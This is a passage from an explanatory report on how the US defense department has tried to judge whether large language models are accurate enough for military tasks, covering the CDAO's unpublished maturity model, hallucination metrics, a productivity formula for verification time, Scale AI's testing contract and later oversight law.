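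The portal's Gemini model used retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looked up documents before answering. A defense official said that by default these seemed to include stored copies of web pages, which would be "catastrophic for accuracy" in work that needs verifiable sources. Users could switch this off, but few would know that they should. Google confirmed that it used the technique but did not answer detailed questions. Sources also complained that the department had provided no formal training, although Joint Base San Antonio directed its staff to an online course.

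The portal displays a reminder to double-check everything it produces. This is sound advice, but it leaves users with the whole burden Martell described and does not help them decide which answers need the most care. According to Fortune (2026), Michael said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. How much of that time the department saves depends on how long someone spends verifying the draft.

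In August 2026 Vincent still described the output of such models as "convincing but not always correct". Meanwhile, the department is using these models for harder work. Mazol plans to put the most advanced ones on secret and top secret networks. The CDAO reports that staff have already created hundreds of thousands of agents, which are AI programs that carry out a series of steps. An early mistake can affect every later step before a person sees the result.

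### Oversight since the launch

The department has also changed what it means by responsible AI. Hegseth now defines it as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department uses securely and lawfully, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Martell would not have objected to truthfulness as a goal, but the new definition does not solve the problem he described, which was finding out whether a particular answer was true.

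There are few people who might work on that. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorized posts for responsible AI by February 2026. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post on GAO's findings.

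For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on how the department oversees AI of all kinds, auditors asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Respondents for three of the projects were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample of the 378 that the department had reported by February, and not all of them used generative AI. Still, the answers suggest that parts of the department had not yet arranged the long-term measurement that Martell left to his successor.

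## How did the department propose to judge whether a model was ready for a task?

Measuring a model over time is of little use unless someone has decided what counts as good enough. On 7 August 2023, before the task force existed, Martell told the journalist Christiane Amanpour that the department had to lay out "a set of use cases … and acceptability conditions". The CDAO reprinted the remark in its slides for the procurement forum and later called these conditions acceptability criteria. They state how well a model must perform before a unit may use it for a particular job. The maturity model would rate what an LLM could do, for comparison with these criteria.

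### Levels borrowed from self-driving cars

Streilein, the CDAO's technology chief, opened a working session on the maturity model on 21 February 2024, the second day of the symposium. He used the example of the scale for self-driving cars, which runs from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where the car needs no human help in any conditions. In *Maturity Model Opening Remarks*, Streilein (2024) proposed choosing a level of automation for each use case in advance and requiring more confidence in the model as the level rose. Firing a weapon would require much more confidence than military planning.

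Under his method, a unit would first list the capabilities its use case needed from generative AI, then rate how much success depended on each, and only then assess an LLM against those needs. For example, a logistics officer asking about fuel consumption would need a model to retrieve figures accurately and write clearly, but the figures would matter far more, so a model that wrote well but misread tables would fail. Lugo had complained that companies tended to start with the tool, and this order has the advantage of starting with the job instead.

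One weakness of the comparison with cars is that driving levels describe how a person and a machine divide the work, not how often the machine makes a mistake. Breaking Defense's *‘Useful’ or ‘dangerous’* (2024) reports that Martell told Congress in March 2024 that companies had claimed level five for generative AI when "we're really at level three, with a couple folks doing some level four stuff". A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions and alerts the driver to take over when it cannot continue, but an LLM gives no such warning when it hallucinates. Streilein's advice that a person must always verify the answers fits level 2 better, where the driver supervises the car constantly. Martell was also rating models on a scale that his office had not finished.

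Streilein said that the maturity model was not "a bar" that would forbid weaker models, according to GovConWire's *CDAO's William Streilein Talks Upcoming LLM Maturity Model*. It would show units what to add to their procedures, such as a human check, to make a model acceptable. This is sensible for office work, where a person can often make up for a model's faults. But criteria that never rule out a model are only advice, and in its call for ideas the CDAO had asked for acceptability criteria at different levels of capability.

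### Nine companies at the workshop

The CDAO received more than 35 proposals from industry. The working session's agenda gave nine companies 20 minutes each to speak and five for questions.

| Subject | Company | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the maturity model | John Snow Labs | Converting benchmark scores into levels |
| | Parsons | A matrix for assigning levels |
| | iWorks | Applying a framework to use cases |
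| Fitting an LLM into work | Microsoft | Measuring the whole technical solution |
| | Scale AI | Treating the LLM as part of a system |
| | Amazon Web Services | How infrastructure supports LLMs |
| Checking the maturity model | BlueHalo | Validation and security testing |
| | Expression | Turning plain questions into database queries |
| | Tenet3 | A scorecard for telling others how mature an LLM is |

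The companies in the middle of the table were right to look beyond the model. A unit normally uses an LLM together with a search tool, filters and a store of documents, and a fault in any of these can spoil the answer. However, Microsoft and Amazon also sell the computing services that these systems run on, so they had reason to make infrastructure part of the test.

Expression's example concerned questions about the use of radio and radar frequencies in a military operation. A narrow task like this is a good place to try out a rating scheme, because testers can run a database query and check whether it returns the right records. There is no equally simple test for an intelligence summary.

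### Parsons's three levels

Ashley Gray, who presented the Parsons scheme, avoided giving an LLM a single overall grade. Gray (2024), in *LLM Maturity Model for AI Risk Management in the DOD*, rated characteristics such as truthfulness, robustness and reading comprehension separately, at one of three levels:

- **Basic** is the minimum acceptable level. Performance may be well below the benchmark, and anything lower is unacceptable.
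- **Developing** means performance slightly below or near the human average, and at or near the benchmark. It is not good enough for unsupervised use.
- **Mature** means performance near or above that of the best humans, and at or above the benchmark. Only this level is suitable for unsupervised use.

To apply the scheme, a unit would break its work into tasks for the LLM, such as searching documents or extracting information, and set the level of each characteristic that each task required. A model could then qualify for one task but not another. Gray left some properties out of the task ratings, including training costs and the computing power a deployed model needs, because these depend on the use case as a whole.

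Gray recommended designing the maturity model around the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In Gray's version, the department's ethical principles, military doctrine and international standards would govern the work. Mapping would identify risks such as poor data and hostile attacks. Measurement would use the three levels. The unit would then manage the model by learning from operators and revising the criteria, so a high rating would not be permanent.

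Comparing models with people is easy to understand, but it can set the wrong standard. The best human experts may not reach the 99.999% accuracy that Martell wanted for some jobs, so a "mature" model could still be too unreliable to use unsupervised. A benchmark average can also hide a few disastrous errors among many harmless ones.

Gray gave the example of a unit choosing among three models for a tool that detects ciphers on a handheld device. Operators would check whether the output was coherent and reasonable. This would catch nonsense, but a coherent answer can be wrong, and operators have nothing to examine when the tool misses a cipher. If no model was mature enough, Gray suggested combining several LLMs, restricting how people used them, or considering a tool other than AI.

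Parsons' *Forging The Future Of AI Innovation In Defense* (2024), Gray's account of the event, adds that the company was invited to advise a follow-up group led by the department.

### An automatic measure that disagreed with experts

Any of these schemes would need scores, and Streilein wanted them to come from objective metrics. His slides listed many, but most don't measure whether a model's output is true. ROUGE, for example, counts how many of the words or phrases in a reference summary also appear in the model's summary. If the reference reads "the bridge is not open," a summary that reads "the bridge is open" can score almost as well as a correct one.

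SelfCheckGPT was one candidate for detecting hallucinations. It gives a model the same prompt several times and compares the answers, on the theory that made-up details will vary more between answers than facts the model learned in training. The CDAO's experiment measured this consistency with two methods: natural language inference (NLI), in which a second model predicts whether one passage supports or contradicts another, and BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context. With either method, a score above 0.5 suggests that hallucination is more likely.

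Subject matter experts also rated the answers for accuracy. Their ratings had a minimal relationship with the BERTScore version of SelfCheckGPT and none with the NLI version. Streilein presented these as initial results and noted that other researchers had found SelfCheckGPT promising, so it may still be useful elsewhere. The experts' ratings may also have contained errors.

Still, there is good reason to expect such a mismatch, because consistency is evidence of truth only when errors tend to vary and correct answers do not. A model can repeat the same error every time if it has learned a falsehood or keeps retrieving the same outdated document. A planner who asks for possible courses of action may also get several different answers that are all sound.

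The result mattered because the department wanted to compare many models across nearly 200 use cases. If an automatic score doesn't track accuracy, a high maturity rating could lead a unit to trust a model that is often wrong. The slides called comparison with experts the gold standard but acknowledged that it is slow. The department would have to make at least some of these comparisons for each kind of job before it could trust an automatic score.

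### When does a model save time?

Blair Johnson of the Georgia Tech Research Institute, whose slides formed part of the same presentation, modeled the cost of checking for the user. In his model, a person asks an LLM for an answer, checks it, and tries again until an answer is acceptable. If the tries are independent and a proportion *p* of answers is acceptable, the person needs 1/*p* tries on average. Each try takes the machine's time plus the checking time. Productivity compared with working unaided is therefore:

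*p* × human time ÷ (machine time + checking time)

A result of 2 means the person finishes twice as fast with the LLM, and anything below 1 means the LLM slows them down. Johnson supplied times for three tasks, and the last two columns come from applying his formula to those times.

| Task | Human time | Machine time | Checking time | Productivity if every answer is acceptable | Break-even acceptance rate |
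|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash script (a short program of computer commands) | 300 s | 3 s | 30 s | 9.1 | 11% |
| Ten-page summary | 2,700 s | 20 s | 1,800 s | 1.5 | 67% |
| Extracting names and other details from a case note | 34 s | 3 s | 34 s | 0.9 | Never |

Having a model write the script is worth trying even if the model is poor, because a programmer can reject eight bad answers and still save time with the ninth. Using a model for extraction is never worthwhile, because checking the list takes as long as making it by hand.

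The slides show different thresholds, 3% and 43%, and a sevenfold gain at 60% acceptance, but these figures do not follow from the formula and Johnson's times. At 60% acceptance, the formula gives a gain of about 5.5 for the script and a loss for the other two tasks. His captions about the maximum gains, nine scripts or one and a half summaries in the time it takes to write one, do match the formula.

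The break-even rates are the same whether the user keeps retrying the LLM or tries it once and does the job by hand if the answer is bad.

Under the formula, as in Martell's argument about validation, the time spent checking limits how much a better model can help. If Johnson's reader spent 30 minutes checking each summary, even a perfect model that wrote summaries instantly would make the reader only one and a half times as fast. To gain more, the department would have to make checking faster, for instance by linking each statement to its source, or accept less checking.

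Johnson acknowledged that his numbers had limits. He had little data, and it came from fairly skilled people. The curves showed averages, and individual results might vary widely. Repeated tries are not really independent, since people get tired or bored and real systems often respond to feedback. Mental effort, computing and the quality of the answer also matter, as well as time.

He expected larger gains for less skilled users, who would have to learn the material before they could do the task alone. That is doubtful where the user has to judge the facts, because the formula counts any answer the user accepts, even if it is wrong. A novice's quick approval of a wrong answer would count as a gain.

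The acceptance rate is also hard to measure, because it varies with the people, the prompts and the model's responses. Johnson thought that large benchmarks built from realistic tasks could help. In another symposium presentation, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, the CDAO's testing staff said that generative AI had made it even more vital to evaluate the human and the AI as a unit. But their shared software tools for testing models were originally designed for computer vision, such as recognizing objects in images.

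### Scale AI's tests

The CDAO hired Scale AI in February 2024, on a one-year contract, to build a framework for testing LLMs. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing and evaluating large language models* describes the plan. People from the department would help write prompts and reference answers, and several layers of reviewers would check that each answer was as good as one from a competent human in the military. The company would keep these prompts and answers, called "holdout datasets", out of training and use them to test existing models. It would also write model cards, short documents that explain where a model performs well and how testers measured its performance.

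Comparing a model's answers with ones that experts had approved was a better way to judge accuracy than SelfCheckGPT. But a person or another model still has to decide whether a new answer is as good as the approved one. This is less clear-cut than checking whether a photograph shows a dog, because two good answers to a military question can differ in wording and emphasis, and a small difference in wording can change the meaning.

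Scale AI planned to automate as much of the testing as possible, so that the department could quickly get a first idea of a new model's performance. Deployed models would eventually alert officials when the models strayed from the subjects they had been tested on. If this worked, it would provide the warning that was missing from Martell's comparison with a level 3 car.

Scale AI would be testing its own customers' products, some of which it had helped to train, and this raised a problem of independence. In its announcement of the contract, the company named OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the organizations that relied on it, and said that its data powered the world's most advanced models. The department could reduce the risk of bias by keeping control of the datasets and having its own experts review the scores.

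### What became of the maturity model

The CDAO missed several dates it had announced. In slides from November 2023, it promised an initial evaluation framework by 31 December. In spring 2024 Lugo told Inside Defense that the office was working to release a first version of the maturity model for comment within a month. Streilein promised version 1.0 by the end of June, with five levels, datasets for comparing models, and a process for bringing a model into a unit's work.

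On 19 June, days before that deadline, the CDAO published its second RFI, on testing and assurance. Respondents had until 13 July to explain how the gaps they had found affected adoption and to propose solutions, according to Perez. The office would use the answers to guide future investment. The RFI was no reason to hold back the maturity model, because the office could have released a first version while asking for improvements.

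The CDAO does not appear to have published the maturity model. The model is not in the office's December 2024 closing summary of the task force's work, or on the web page where the office posts that summary and other material on generative AI. An internal version may exist, but it could not fulfill Streilein's aim of showing industry what the department needed.

CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a different aid, a set of assessments for people who run generative AI projects, with 33 tools added to an earlier toolkit for responsible AI. A prescreening guide helps them decide whether generative AI suits their need. This covers part of Streilein's first step, but it leaves each project to make its own judgment and gives no common rating of models.

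### The current rules on testing

The department now has more guidance on testing AI in general than on testing LLMs. In May 2024 the CDAO (2024) announced four frameworks, which cover the model alone, the model inside a larger system, its effect on the people who use it, and its performance in realistic missions. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, deals with testing during development. The office acknowledges on its web page on the subject that the necessary methods and tools are still emerging.

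The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025) surveyed academic research and industry practice, described LLM testing as "nascent", and produced a framework of the tasks an LLM can do and the characteristics testers should evaluate. The CDAO had asked companies for a very similar framework in 2023.

According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a manual from the department's operational test office requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. The rule is sound but hard to apply to commercial LLMs, because developers train them on vast collections of text. Unless a developer discloses the contents, a tester cannot be sure that a published document is new to the model. Private test questions, like those Scale AI was to write, are less likely to have been in the training data.

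Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, also found that the armed services have no joint standard for how much evidence a system needs. If the Air Force approves an AI tool that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance, the Navy does not have to review the Air Force's evidence before testing the tool for ship turbines. Some new testing would be necessary because ship turbines differ from aircraft engines, but Courtney objects that the services can also disagree about sample sizes, statistical methods and which attacks to simulate.

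The department also now has less time to judge models. In January 2026 Hegseth directed the CDAO to arrange for the department to receive the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Courtney reports that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to approve software for their networks. Hegseth wrote in his memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This may well be true of a tool that drafts routine letters, but it cannot be true of every use. The maturity model was meant to distinguish the uses where it is true from those where it is not.

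The same memorandum told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Those requirements could in principle include the department's own testing rules. The under secretary's office also publishes the guidance on developmental testing and has overseen the CDAO since August 2025, as GAO notes. The same official is therefore responsible for speeding up the work and for much of the guidance that might slow it.

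Congress has since revived the central idea of the maturity model in law. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires a team under the head of the CDAO to write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. The team must set assessment levels based on each use case's risk, and the framework must include performance standards and test procedures. The framework must also let the department use other federal agencies' assessments, which could avoid some repeated work.

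This framework is due by 1 June 2027, about three years after Streilein had expected to release the maturity model. The department has to assess its major AI systems under the framework by 1 January 2028. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year and meets further conditions, such as a link to an information system whose compromise would cause serious harm. A small unit's experimental tool could therefore go unassessed even if its errors were dangerous.
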